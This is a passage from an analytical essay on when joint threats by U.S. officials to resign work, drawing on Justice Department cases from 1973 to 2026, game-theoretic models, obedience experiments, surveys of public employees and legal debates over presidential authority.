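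The deportation campaign meanwhile led many detained immigrants to sue. The chief federal judge in Minnesota complained that Homeland Security officials had violated dozens of court orders. Julie Le, a lawyer on temporary assignment to the office, told a judge she wished he would hold her in contempt so she could get 24 hours' sleep, according to MPR News (2026). She soon left the assignment, but exhaustion explains her departure at least as well as protest does. Another judge held the government in contempt for moving a man to Texas against a court order, and made it pay for his flight home. FOX 9's *Minnesota's top federal prosecutor faces staffing crisis amid legal challenges* describes missed deadlines, two contempt findings against the office's lawyers within days, and a gun case that a judge threw out shortly before trial.

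The resignations clearly did harm, mostly to fraud and gun prosecutions and to detainees whose court orders nobody had time to carry out. They did little harm to the officials who had made the decisions about Good, and in the weeks after the prosecutors left, the department did not open the investigation they had wanted.

The vacancies also let the administration choose different people. Rosen planned to put his new management team under Joseph Teirab, a former prosecutor who had run for Congress as a Republican in 2024, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune (2026). An application form for jobs in the office asked candidates how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, according to New York Times reporting quoted by AlterNet. Prosecutors who stayed and pressed a case internally could also lose their jobs. The department fired a Minnesota prosecutor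 who was investigating an ICE officer for possible civil rights crimes, according to CBS News' *Federal prosecutor fired after investigating ICE officer for civil rights offenses*.

### The departures of late 2026

Sheri Mecklenburg, a veteran prosecutor in Chicago, used the word "protest" when she retired in September 2026. She had led the prosecution of the "Broadview Six," a group charged over a demonstration against the immigration crackdown in Chicago, and a judge was considering a criminal investigation connected with the crackdown. She left after a warning that she could be fired for defending herself, according to Raw Story's *DOJ prosecutor abruptly quits as judge weighs criminal probe over Trump crackdown* (2026). She suggested that the Justice Department's leaders had made her take the blame, according to Raw Story's *'Reprehensible': Todd Blanche's DOJ under fire as prosecutor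 'retires under protest'* (2026). Her protest was therefore mainly about her own treatment, and she is not known to have refused an order.

The motives behind the resignations that followed the November midterms are much less clear. Republicans had lost control of Congress, and Reuters noted in *US DOJ assistant attorney-general John Eisenberg resigns from post*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that it is not unusual for senior officials to leave after such a defeat. Some of those who left the Justice Department seem to have done less than the White House wanted, while others may have left for ordinary reasons.

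John Eisenberg, the national security chief whom Blanche reportedly ordered to resign, comes closest to the cases in this history. *Not With a Bang, But a Whimper* (Vance, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg Law reporting that he had resisted subpoenas that would have forced reporters to reveal their sources. If that is right, he was forced out for objecting internally and did not resign in protest.

Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, had defended some of Trump's broadest claims of power in court. A source told CBS News that he decided to leave partly because Stephen Miller, the incoming White House chief of staff, thought he wasn't aggressive enough. Jason Reding Quiñones, the U.S. attorney in Miami, had overseen the "grand conspiracy" investigation of former officials who had investigated Trump. He left after officials in Washington grew frustrated with his management, according to Associated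 Press' *2 Justice Department officials resign* (2026), and he thanked Trump warmly when he resigned. Earlier that year, the department had replaced a prosecutor on the same investigation who had questioned the strength of the case. Dhillon also resigned, and praised her own record in her resignation letter.

Two more leaders of the Civil Rights Division were about to leave by late November. One was retiring after 21 years there, and a spokeswoman said both moves were "planned well in advance" (Fiallo, 2026, *More Trump Officials Jump Ship in Ballooning Midterm Exodus*). On the present evidence, none of these departures counts as a protest resignation.

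On November 9 Aakash Singh, a senior aide to Todd Blanche, held a conference call with the country's U.S. attorneys. He told them the Justice Department was on a "wartime footing" for Trump's last two years, and that anyone unwilling to pursue the president's priorities aggressively should consider resigning, according to two people who spoke to MS NOW and were cited in Raw Story's *Todd Blanche lieutenant warns prosecutors to get on 'wartime footing' or quit* (2026). Leah Foley, the U.S. attorney in Massachusetts, called it "a pep talk" but confirmed that Singh had asked prosecutors to reflect on whether they still wanted the job. A department spokeswoman said the remark was about public safety and that Singh never said anyone would be forced out.

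Even in Foley's milder version, a senior official was inviting prosecutors to leave if they had doubts. An individual prosecutor gains no leverage by threatening to do what her superiors have just suggested, but the department could still be vulnerable to a large group leaving at once. Political Wire's *A Diminished Justice Department* (2026) cites a New York Times report that many career officials, including some who broadly supported the department's mission, were thinking of leaving to avoid "two grim years of partisan combat." As more people leave for reasons like this, the next group to resign becomes harder to replace.

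### Why the public record is misleading

Clark and CREW counted only officials who resigned, either without making a threat or after a threat failed. Officials who stayed because their threats worked appear in neither count, so we cannot use the counts to estimate how often threats work.

Successful threats can stay hidden because the president does not want to look weak and the officials want to go on working with him. The story of the 2004 hospital visit came out three years later, and newspapers reported the threats of January 2021 only after Trump and the officials had left office. An official who won a similar argument over a less dramatic order might never mention it.

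Failed threats can also go unrecorded. An official may threaten to resign, lose the argument and stay, which is embarrassing, or leave months later and cite family reasons. Sassoon's conditional offer to resign is known only because her letter became public.

The distortion depends on whether successful or failed threats are more likely to become public. Suppose that half of all threats work. If every failure becomes public but only one success in five does, the public record will show five failures for every success. If those rates are reversed, it will show five successes for every failure. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A president may also decide against some orders because he expects his officials to resign, and those decisions leave no trace.

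A better study would start with disputed orders instead of resignations. Researchers could list the orders that government lawyers challenged in a given period, then use archives and interviews to find out whether anyone threatened to resign over each one. They would still depend on officials' memories, but they would find some of the cases that a count of resignations misses because the threat worked and nobody left.

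### Five cases side by side

| | 1973: Cox | 2004: surveillance | 2021: Jeffrey Clark | 2025: Adams | 2026: Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank of objectors** | Attorney general and deputy | Acting attorney general, FBI director, senior lawyers | Acting attorney general, his deputy, division heads, White House counsel | Acting U.S. attorney, acting heads of a division and a section, line prosecutors | Career supervisors and prosecutors |
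| **Secrecy** | Public the same evening | Secret for three years | Public within three weeks | Letters public almost at once | Departures public, reasons leaked |
| **Unity** | Two refused, the third complied | About ten ready to resign, but only Mueller's threat is known to have reached Bush | Everyone reached on the call, and several told Trump in person | Seven resigned within two days, but without a joint threat | About a dozen resigned within days, with no known joint threat |
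| **Available successors** | Bork, that evening | White House counsel signed, but Mueller was hard to replace | Jeffrey Clark, who would have had few senior staff | Sullivan, Bacon and Bove himself | Prosecutors from other states and military lawyers |
| **Likely reaction in Congress** | Hostile, with Democrats in control and Republican leaders wavering | Republican control, but risk of exposure and hearings | Democratic House, with the electoral count three days away | Republican control, little risk to Trump | Republican control, little risk to Trump |
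| **Result** | Cox dismissed, but Nixon soon accepted a new prosecutor | Disputed activities changed | Not appointed, letter not sent | Charges dropped, but permanently | No investigation in the weeks that followed, and the office badly weakened |

In 2004 and 2021, senior officials spoke to the president before any of them had resigned. In 2025 and 2026, those who resigned held lower posts in the department, and their superiors supported the order. Talking Points Memo contrasts this with 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy refused an order themselves. Lower rank matters because a subordinate's threat goes first to a boss, who can accept the resignation without involving the president. There are also more people above a lower-ranking objector who can sign in his place.

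But the cases differ in nearly every row of the table, so it cannot show which difference decided the outcome. Perhaps Sassoon failed because she was alone, because she was too junior, or because Congress was friendly to Trump. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they were chosen because they were famous.

A small number of cases can still rule out simple claims about when resignation threats work. Richardson could not save Cox in 1973, so high rank does not guarantee success. Bush gave way while his own party controlled Congress, so a threat can work without an opposition Congress. Jeffrey Clark was ready to take over in 2021, so a president may back down even when he has a willing successor.

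The cases are much weaker evidence of how often group threats to resign work. The two clearest examples both succeeded, but they were not randomly chosen. Even if such threats worked only 22 percent of the time, two randomly chosen ones would both succeed about one time in twenty. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether joint threats usually succeed or usually fail.

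## What models, experiments and surveys say about who joins

A group threat to resign works only if enough people join it, and each official usually has to decide without knowing what the others will do. The famous cases show little about how officials choose, because most of the testimony comes from people who joined. Researchers have studied the question indirectly, using mathematical models of when officials quit, experiments on defiance, personnel records and surveys of public employees. None of this research is specifically about joint threats, but it gives some idea of who would join one.

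### Why moderates quit and extremists wait

In *Quitting in Protest* (2020), Cameron and de Figueiredo model a president and a career official over two presidential terms. Policies are points on a line, with the status quo at zero. The official wants to move policy to the right, either slightly or a long way. A friendly president also wants to move it right, and a hostile one wants to move it left. Cameron and de Figueiredo call any official who cares about policy a "zealot," however moderate her views, and one who only wants the job a "slacker."

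Each term runs in the same order:

1. The president and the official each decide how much effort to put into drafting a new policy. More effort gives a better chance of a workable draft but costs more.
2. The president chooses between the workable drafts, if there are any, and the status quo.
3. The official either stays and helps carry out the president's choice, or quits. If she quits, a slacker replaces her and the policy goes ahead anyway.

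Quitting therefore does nothing to stop the policy. The official gains "clean hands," because a bad policy is easier to live with if she is not the one carrying it out. But she gives up any influence in the next term, when the president may be friendlier. She quits if she would lose more by taking part now than she expects to gain by still being there later.

In this model, when a hostile president moves policy left, every official on the right suffers the same immediate loss, because policy has moved the same distance away from all of them. But officials who want sweeping change have much more to gain from a future friendly president than those who are almost content with the status quo, so they stay and wait while the moderates quit.

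Suppose a friendly president would want policy at 0.75 and has an even chance of winning the next election. Under Cameron and de Figueiredo's equations, an official whose ideal policy is 0.5 gains about 0.06 from staying in government, and one whose ideal is 1.5 gains about 0.25. If the hostile president now moves policy to −0.2, each official loses 0.2 by staying, so the first leaves and the second stays. If he moves it to −0.75, the loss exceeds the gain even for the more extreme official, and both leave.

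When a friendly president wants to go further than moderate officials like, most of them quit too. A few whose views are closer to the president's stay on, hoping to draft something milder next time.

As the two parties alternate in power, moderates on both sides leave, and the agency ends up with extremists and slackers. The president who drove the moderates out loses little, since he has his policy and someone to carry it out. A later president from the other party loses more, because the experts who would have helped him have left. Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that presidents gain from making policy in the White House even though it drives good people out of the agencies.

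A group threat would be hard to organize because slackers have no reason to join, and extremists who have decided to wait have the most to lose by leaving. Each wave of protest resignations would therefore make the next threat harder to organize.

Cameron and de Figueiredo's model assumes that a replacement is always available and that resignations never stop a policy, which rules out the leverage a group threat depends on. The model does allow for mass departures, because it assumes that all the zealots in an agency want the same policy, so if one prefers to leave, they all do. But the officials cannot tell the president beforehand that they will all go, and he has no reason to care if they leave. The model fits the protest resignations since 2017 much better than it fits the events of 2004 or 2021, when presidents changed course to keep their officials.

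Cameron and de Figueiredo's analysis is also mainly about career officials. They expect less conflict between a president and his own appointees, but think their reasoning may apply to some appointees, such as Jim Mattis, who resigned as defense secretary in December 2018 over Trump's change of policy on Syria.

### A president who can fire only some of his staff

*Presidential directives in a resistant bureaucracy* (Acs 2020) models a president who needs both appointees and career staff to carry out a directive but can remove only the appointees. The president can see whether the directive succeeds but not how much each official contributed, so he may punish an appointee for a failure that career staff caused.

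Acs finds that the power to issue directives and remove subordinates can help a president get what he wants, but does not guarantee it. That uncertainty affects when a president issues a directive, how ambitious it is and which agencies it targets. Acs uses this to explain why agencies complied unevenly with two directives in President Clinton's order on regulatory planning. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, a study of 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004, similarly found that agencies more insulated from the president responded less to orders the White House had drawn up without their input.

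Career staff can thus restrain a president to some extent without threatening anything. In Acs's model, though, the president can threaten to remove officials but they do not threaten to leave, so the model does not show whether appointees and career staff would back each other. It does suggest that losing career staff would affect a president differently from losing appointees. If career staff are obstructing a directive and he cannot fire them, he may welcome their resignations.

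Alexander and Holloway (2026), in *Fire At Will*, model a president who can fire career staff too and can always replace them with members of his own party. In the model, officials from the other party who expect to be fired whatever they do have no reason to work hard, so job protections do more good when a president inherits more of these officials. If presidents could replace people that easily, a threat by career staff to resign as a group would be hopeless, because the president could always find compliant successors. But the Minnesota U.S. attorney's office was still badly short of prosecutors weeks after the resignations of January 2026, which suggests that skilled people are harder to replace than the model assumes.

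### Seven officials and a threat that needs five

An invented example shows what these models leave out. Seven officials are considering a joint threat to resign, and the president will back down if at least five join. Success is worth 10 to each of the seven, including any who stay out. If fewer than five join, the threat fails and each official who joined loses 20.

One of the seven has to decide whether to join. If three or fewer of her six colleagues join, the threat fails whatever she does, and she loses 20 by joining. If exactly four join, she would be the fifth, and the threat succeeds only if she joins. If five or six join, the threat succeeds without her, and she gets 10 either way.

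| Colleagues who join | Her result if she joins | Her result if she stays out | Gain from joining | Probability if each joins with 0.5 | Probability if each joins with 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −20 | 0 | −20 | 0.656 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 0.234 | 0.246 |
| 5 or 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.655 |

The probabilities come from the binomial formula. If each colleague joins independently with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of the six join is C(6, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(6 − *k*), where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from six. When *p* is 0.8, the chance that exactly four join is 15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2² = 0.246.

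Her expected gain is each possible gain multiplied by its probability:

- At 0.5: (−20 × 0.656) + (10 × 0.234) = about −10.8
- At 0.8: (−20 × 0.099) + (10 × 0.246) = about +0.5

Both figures compare joining with staying out. At 0.5, joining is worth about −9.7 to her, and staying out is worth about 1.1 because her colleagues may succeed without her.

The official should join if she thinks each colleague is at least 77 percent likely to do so. But her gain never rises above about 0.8, however confident she becomes, because colleagues who are almost certain to join hardly need her. A threat like this can fail because everyone fears too few will join, or because several people rely on the others to join.

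A call among colleagues can help with both problems. It can raise her estimate of how many will join, as the conference call of January 2021 presumably did for the division heads. She can also learn from it whether she is needed. If she finds out that exactly four others will join, her gain rises from a fraction of a point to 10 points. Colleagues can also make conditional promises. If everyone agrees to join only when at least four others do, nobody risks the 20-point loss.

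Calling on colleagues to join can also backfire. If only two people speak up, an official who was considering joining knows that the threat is hopeless. Promises are also easy to make, and someone who privately plans not to resign has a reason to promise to join, because that encourages the others. A promise made in front of close colleagues is probably more reliable, since breaking it would be embarrassing.

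The example simplifies a great deal. All seven officials have the same stakes, know that five is enough, and decide once, at the same moment. The president only counts how many join, whereas a real one could dismiss the organizer or win over one of the five before the others commit. Officials who stay out face no penalty, and nobody abandons the group for a better job.

How much an official loses if the threat fails matters most. If she lost 2 instead of 20, she would gain about 1 by joining, even when each colleague was only 50 percent likely to join. Trump's officials in January 2021 were closer to this position because they had little time left in their jobs. An official who would quit over the order whatever her colleagues did is also closer to it, since she gives up little by joining a threat first. The moderates in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model are therefore the natural people to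 recruit, provided someone asks them before they leave.

The result also depends on the assumption that colleagues decide independently. Suppose instead that all six follow the same respected boss, with an 80 percent chance that they all join and a 20 percent chance that none do. Joining then has an expected value of −4 compared with staying out, because her decision can never change the outcome. A purely calculating official therefore has the least reason to join a united group, even though it may look like the safest one to join. Real officials probably join united groups anyway, out of loyalty or because they would be ashamed not to.

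### What people do when others refuse first

The best-known experiment on this kind of influence is one of Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. Participants did not know that the shocks were fake. In the version Milgram used as a baseline, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level, 450 volts, and the other 14 refused to go on before reaching it.

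In a variation that Milgram published in 1965, each participant worked alongside two other "teachers," who were actors. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts, and the other at 210. Ninety percent of participants (36 of 40) refused to continue to the maximum shock, compared with 35 percent in the comparison group. Actors who obeyed throughout had a much smaller effect, with 28 percent of participants (11 of 40) refusing.

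This fits the idea that officials are more likely to object if they know that others will. But Milgram's participants had almost nothing to lose, since they kept their payment whatever they did and saw that nothing happened to the two actors who refused. They could also end the victim's apparent pain by stopping, whereas an official who resigns may lose her career and see a colleague carry out the order anyway. The participants had already seen two people refuse, but an official joining a threat usually has only a promise that others will resign.

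Most participants who refused told Milgram afterwards that they would have done so without the others' example. That is hard to believe, because so few people had refused on their own. It is also a reason for caution about surveys that ask officials how they would behave, since people may not realize how much other people's actions influence them.

### What public employees say they would do

In *Why Public Employees Rebel*, Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander (2020) gave U.S. federal employees descriptions of a policy that someone had asked them to carry out. The descriptions varied at random in who was asking, how good a solution the policy was, whether it was ethical, how likely it was to harm people, and whether refusing would bring punishment. The employees then rated how likely they were to comply, delay, object to the person who asked, talk to the press or leak information.

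Employees' view of the policy mattered most. Federal Times (2019), in a column about the research, reported that they were 17 percentage points less likely to say they would obey if they considered the policy the worst solution to the problem instead of the best. Their answers did not differ significantly between a policy they considered the best and one they considered merely appropriate. Employees were about 10 points more likely to comply with a supervisor or an agency appointee than with a coworker, and more likely still to comply with the president. The risk of punishment made almost no difference.

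If that were true of real decisions, presidents would gain little by threatening to punish dissenters. But the punishment was imaginary, so respondents had nothing to lose, as Hollibaugh and colleagues recognize. Only 3.7 percent of the employees they contacted took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. The study also shows little about resignation, which was not among the forms of resistance that Federal Times describes.

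In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) asked Brazilian federal officials about quitting. They ran the survey between July and September 2017, when Michel Temer was president. Temer had taken office after Congress impeached his elected predecessor, and a recording had recently appeared to catch him engaging in bribery. Of 26,616 officials in 14 institutions, 3,999 (15 percent) responded, and 1,695 completed all the main questions.

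The officials were asked how often they would react in various ways if management insisted on a policy they were convinced was against the public interest and could seriously harm society. Of these officials, 64.3 percent said they would often or always try to persuade management to stop, and 33.7 percent said they would often or always quit if they had to carry out the policy. Between 24 and 38 percent, depending on the kind of sabotage, said they would often or always engage in it, for example by privately disobeying or informing the media. Only 7.5 percent said they would rarely or never do any of these things.

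Schuster and colleagues also measured how motivated officials felt to serve the public, on a five-point scale. Each additional point went with an increase of about 0.7 points in willingness to object, 0.5 in willingness to quit and 0.2 in willingness to sabotage, all on scales from 0 to 4. Managers were more willing than other staff to object and to quit, but less willing to sabotage. This is modestly encouraging for group threats, because managers would be the hardest for a president to replace.

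Officials who would quit were also more likely to resist in other ways. Among those who would often quit, 79 percent would often object, compared with 56 percent of the rest, and 11 percent would often engage in sabotage, compared with 3 percent. So if the first group left, the remaining officials would resist less, as Hirschman had warned.

The Brazilian results on punishment differ from the American ones. Brazilian officials who felt closely supervised or easy to dismiss were less willing to sabotage, but no less willing to object or quit. Schuster and colleagues suggest that keeping a government job may matter more in Brazil, where private employers offer fewer alternatives.

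The figure for quitting is hard to interpret. A person can quit a job only once, so "often" makes little sense as an answer. Some managers may also have meant that they would give up their managerial post but remain tenured civil servants, a much smaller sacrifice than leaving government.

### Who actually leaves

Personnel records show who actually left, rather than who said they would. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) followed about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees, the military departments and sensitive agencies. It estimated how a new president affected an employee's chance of leaving in a given year, controlling for factors such as age, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

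Only the highest-ranking managers clearly left at a higher rate under a new president. In an ordinary year, about 7.7 percent of the roughly 7,000 career members of the Senior Executive Service, which is made up of these managers, left government. In a new president's first year, 9.3 percent left, or about 110 more people. Lower-ranking employees hardly reacted, perhaps because they have less contact with a new administration and less influence to lose.

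Senior managers were also more likely to leave if they worked for a liberal agency under a Republican president or a conservative agency under a Democrat. This gap was widest in the president's third year, at 1.7 percentage points. An estimated 25.9 percent of senior managers left over three years in the least favorable case, when a new president was ideologically opposed to the agency and showed little interest in its work. The estimate was 19.8 percent for a favored agency that was ideologically aligned with the president, with no change of president. The first figure is nearly a third higher, but about three-quarters of senior managers stayed even in that case.

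Bolton and colleagues found that employees in the grade just below the senior managers were about 1.1 percentage points less likely to leave in a president's first year than in other years. They suspect that these employees stayed because departures above them created openings. If that is right, officials who resign as a group also open up promotions for their deputies, and some of the deputies may take them.

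The records support Cameron and de Figueiredo's claim that policy disagreement drives officials out, but they cannot show whether moderates leave first. Bolton and colleagues used a survey of experts to measure the ideology of agencies, not of individual employees, so a moderate and a radical at the same agency look identical in the data. In presidents' second terms, senior managers in agencies at odds with the president were less likely to leave than others. Some may have been waiting for the next election, as the model predicts. But the unhappiest may already have left, or the president's appointees may have learned to trust those who stayed.

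Cameron and de Figueiredo's assumption that officials who quit lose all influence over policy also looks doubtful. According to *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, an April 2026 conference paper that uses LinkedIn data, federal employees who care about policy disproportionately move to non-profit organizations, where they continue to influence it. If officials lose less influence by leaving than the model assumes, more of them should be willing to leave, and their threats to do so should be easier to believe.

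### From surveys and turnover to a crisis

In both the models and the data, officials who dislike a president's policies are more likely to leave, and when they do, the agency loses some of its most determined objectors. Milgram's variation and the seven-official example both suggest that an official's choice depends heavily on what she thinks her colleagues will do. The surveys captured almost none of this effect because they asked each official to imagine deciding alone.

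Hypothetical questions also leave out most of what makes the decision difficult. An official with a mortgage may find it easy to say in a survey that they would quit. Brazilian civil servants who resisted their superiors told researchers about threats and lawsuits, the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports, and those in managerial posts could lose those posts even if they had tenure. In the United States, Moynihan's *Federal government employees are not ok* reports that only one in four federal employees in a recent survey believed they could report wrongdoing without retribution. Fear that widespread would probably keep many people from joining a joint threat to resign, whatever they said in a survey. But surveys could also miss people who would join. Daniel Levin, for example, might not have predicted in a questionnaire that a hospital visit would lead him to sign a resignation letter.

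There is also little evidence on how the public would respond to protest resignations, and there seems to be no published experiment on how voters react to them. A useful experiment would describe the same presidential order to every participant and randomly vary whether nobody, one official or a department's whole leadership resigned over it. It could also vary whether those who resigned were the president's own appointees. The results for the president's supporters would be the most important, since pressure from Nixon's own party mattered so much in 1973.

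Ordinary turnover is an even weaker guide to who joins than the surveys. A manager who leaves in a president's first year has usually had months to think and find another job, and may be retiring anyway, whereas officials facing a disputed order may have only an afternoon to decide. These officials are also few and know one another, so one respected colleague can change the outcome, an effect that would barely show in an average over millions of employees. Bolton and colleagues also excluded political appointees, who made most of the threats in 2004 and nearly all of them in 2021.

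## Whether officials should use the threat: the legal and ethical arguments

Officials who could organize a joint threat to resign still have to decide whether they should. Americans elect a president to run the executive branch, and a successful threat lets unelected officials change his decision.

### The democratic objection

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president. According to unitary executive theory, this gives him control of the whole executive branch, and in stronger versions it also gives him the final word within that branch on what the law requires. On this view, his subordinates have only the authority he delegates to them. They can argue with him until he decides, but then they should carry out his decision or leave.

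Officials who jointly threaten to resign are bargaining with the president. The more damage their departure would do, the stronger their position, and much of that damage would fall on people who depend on a working Justice Department and have no part in the dispute. The bargaining is also usually secret. Voters reelected George W. Bush in November 2004 without knowing that his officials had nearly resigned over a surveillance program, or what he had conceded to keep them.

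Officials could use the same threat to stop a president from restraining the government. Suppose a new president decides to end a surveillance program because he thinks it is illegal, and the heads of the intelligence agencies tell him they will all resign if he does. Many people who admired Comey's threat to resign in 2004 would call that blackmail. To defend one threat and condemn the other, they need a reason that does not depend on which policy they prefer.

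### The argument over generals

Much of the writing on resignation threats is about military officers. In 2014 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that he might recommend sending American troops into ground attacks alongside Iraqi forces, which President Obama wanted to avoid. Retired officers, commentators and members of Congress urged Dempsey to resign over Obama's strategy. *Beyond the Resignation Debate* (Golby, 2015) quotes one of these critics as arguing that even a private threat "might well change a bad policy." Golby, an Army officer and political scientist, replied that it is never good for elected leaders to fear threats from their own military.

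The political scientist Peter Feaver holds that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong." He thinks officers have enough ways to object without resigning. In a passage reprinted in *Should General Dempsey Resign?* (Snider, 2014), Feaver says they can argue against a plan in private, give Congress their honest advice when asked, and correct the record if civilians misrepresent what they said. The historian Richard Kohn objects to threatening resignation as much as to resigning. In an op-ed that a blog reposted as *COLLECTIVE MADNESS* (2009), he wrote that an officer who does either over a policy decision "commits a political act."

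Kohn also argues in *On Resignation* that a resignation would probably not change the policy. It could still do harm, because presidents who expect their generals to threaten to resign have reason to choose generals for political loyalty and to stop confiding in the others. The country would then lose the candid advice that Feaver's argument relies on. In *Resign in Protest?*, Feaver (2017) concludes that advocates of resignation understate these harms and exaggerate the benefits.

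Don Snider, who taught at West Point, and James Dubik, a retired general, defend resignation in rare cases. Snider argues that officers owe the country the honest use of their expertise, and that this leaves them a narrow "protected space" for dissent. Dubik's *Taking a "Pro" Position on Principled Resignation* argues that generals should answer for strategic decisions made in the capital, just as soldiers answer for what they do in battle. He thinks a general may resign quietly over a war that wastes lives.

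Golby doubts that either exception would stay narrow. A general could describe almost any strategy he disliked as wasting lives, and a senior resignation in wartime would soon become public. If the profession judged an order immoral, as Snider's reasoning seems to require, the whole officer corps should logically disobey, which is far more dangerous than one resignation.

Golby also points out that Snider and Dubik, who defend resignation, do not support threats meant to coerce civilian leaders, so they would not let a group of generals threaten to quit over a policy. Veterans are more permissive. The share who agreed that a senior officer should resign in protest over an "unwise" order rose from 27 percent in 1999 to 59 percent in 2014. Yet according to The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020), no active-duty general or admiral had resigned on principle in the previous twenty years,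 although some had retired early.

These arguments apply only partly to civilians. Generals command the country's weapons and serve presidents of both parties, so each new president has to be able to trust the generals he inherits. Career officials also serve presidents of both parties, but they don't command weapons. The same concern doesn't apply to political appointees, because the president chose them and his successor will replace them. Mueller, whose threat probably mattered most in 2004, falls somewhere in between, because an FBI director commands thousands of armed agents and has a ten-year term so that he can outlast the president who appointed him.

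Feaver's alternatives also work only if officials can speak freely and the president hears them. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns without fearing retaliation. In 2004 Comey's advice reached the president's staff weeks before it reached the president. Officials have a better case for threatening to resign when their superiors have blocked ordinary advice.

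### Loyalty to law, and the difference between a threat and a warning

Federal officials swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president, so they can object to an illegal order without being disloyal to their office. Employees of AI companies swear no such oath and would need a different justification. Ingber (2018) argues in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* that if officials were merely extensions of the president, and any opposition to him was illegitimate, they would have to break the law whenever he wanted them to. She calls that untenable, and few supporters of presidential control would defend it.

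Ingber, a law professor, also disputes the idea that all of an official's authority comes from the president. Congress gives some powers directly to particular officials. The surveillance law at issue in 2004, for example, requires the attorney general or another named official to approve each application to the court. An attorney general who refuses to approve a defective application is doing a job that elected legislators gave him. Strict believers in the unitary executive would answer that Congress cannot divide the president's power in this way.

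A threat to resign leaves the decision with the president, who keeps every legal power he had. He can accept the resignations, appoint other people and go ahead, so critics of such threats may find it harder to explain what a resignation takes from him. Gary Cohn interfered more with Trump's authority when he took a letter that would have ended the South Korean trade agreement off the president's desk, because Trump could not overrule an objection he did not know about.

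A threat to resign also gives the executive information he needs. If his senior lawyers really will leave when he signs an order, they are warning him of a consequence when they say so beforehand, and they would serve him badly by hiding it. But if they would stay, or would leave only to punish him, they are using the threat to coerce him. A fair test is to ask each official whether she would still leave if she knew it would change nothing.

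Of the officials in the earlier cases, Richardson passes this test more easily than Daniel Levin. Richardson resigned in 1973 knowing that Nixon would find someone else to dismiss Cox. Levin's case is more doubtful because he gave Comey a signed resignation letter in 2004 partly in the hope of changing minds at the White House, and he was not sure he agreed with the legal objection.

The test also counts against conditional promises, which make group threats easier to organize. In the example of the seven officials, each could avoid the risk of failure by promising to join only if at least four others did. But someone who will resign only if enough others join cannot say that her conscience leaves her no choice. As a group arranges its promises more carefully to be effective, its threat becomes more like bargaining than a warning.

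### Goldsmith's memorandum on the president's legal authority

Jack Goldsmith defended the president's authority on the day Mueller took his objection to Bush, even though Goldsmith was himself thinking of resigning. Opinions from his Office of Legal Counsel normally settle the law for the executive branch, but the attorney general or the president can overrule them. On March 11, 2004, Gonzales told Goldsmith that Bush had interpreted the law for himself and that the Justice Department should not contradict him. Goldsmith accepted this in a one-page memorandum to Comey the next day. He reasoned that Bush was commander in chief and had a constitutional duty to see that the laws were faithfully executed, so his determination that the surveillance program was lawful bound the whole branch, including Comey when he used the attorney general's powers.

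Goldsmith still believed that parts of the program lacked legal support. If a president's finding binds officials who think it is wrong, they can only go along with it or resign. By this reasoning, resigning is the proper way to refuse, and Sally Yates was wrong to stay in her post in 2017 and order lawyers not to defend the travel ban.

Mueller took a different position. According to his notes, he told Bush that he had an "independent obligation" to ensure that the FBI acted legally, and that a presidential order alone could not satisfy it. An official who believes this can refuse the order and wait for the president to dismiss him. But Mueller planned to resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without the attorney general's advice, so in practice he too would have left the final decision to Bush.

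The memorandum dealt only with whether the FBI could lawfully keep cooperating, so it is not a complete theory of executive power. A president's determination also does not bind judges, and that month the surveillance court's presiding judge prepared to bar evidence from the program. But the memorandum shows that an official can accept the president's final word and also threaten to resign, because Goldsmith accepted it while he was considering such a threat.

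### Illegality and bad policy

The intelligence chiefs in the invented example want to keep a policy that the president has decided to end, whereas the officials in 2004 said the law forbade what the president wanted. This distinction is the most promising reason for treating the two threats differently, because a president gets his authority from the same law that limits it. An official who objects to a policy can claim only that her judgment is better than the president's.

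Ingber sorts the ways an official can resist into four zones:

- The law requires some resistance, such as refusing to commit a war crime or to falsify a report.
- Other acts are optional but within an official's authority, such as writing a critical memo or reporting wrongdoing through protected channels.
- A third group is lawful but unauthorized, so the official can act but may lose her job. Ingber puts Yates's refusal here and treats it as a refusal on policy grounds.
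- The last group is illegal, such as most leaks of classified information.

The same act can fall into different zones depending on the official's reason for it. Ingber proposes that the better the reason, the more forceful the official can be. Policy disagreement is the weakest reason and justifies little more than questions and dissenting memos. Broken norms and disputes about evidence are stronger reasons, and illegality and abuse are the strongest.

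A group threat to resign is a forceful step, so under this scheme it needs a strong reason. But officials can often find a legal argument against a policy they dislike. Yates had written that she was not convinced the travel ban was lawful, so even Ingber's example depends on whose account of her reasons one accepts. The intelligence chiefs could likewise say that the law obliges them to protect the country.

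One test of officials' objections is whether they would raise them against a policy they liked. The Justice Department's leaders did well on this test in 2004, because Comey was willing to concede that the program was valuable and the department had accepted most of it. Still, the disagreement was narrower than the drama suggests. Both Goldsmith's opinion of May 2004 and the John Yoo opinion it replaced argued that the commander in chief may disregard the surveillance law, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out in a critical commentary. The two sides disagreed about how far that power reached, so this was a case of disputed legality.

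In January 2021, Trump had the legal power to replace Rosen with Clark, so the officials were threatening to resign over a lawful personnel decision. They objected because Clark would then send a letter containing a false statement about the department's findings. Under Ingber's scheme, the law may require officials to refuse to falsify a document. The democratic objection is also weakest here, since voters had just chosen someone else and the letter was part of an attempt to keep Trump in office.

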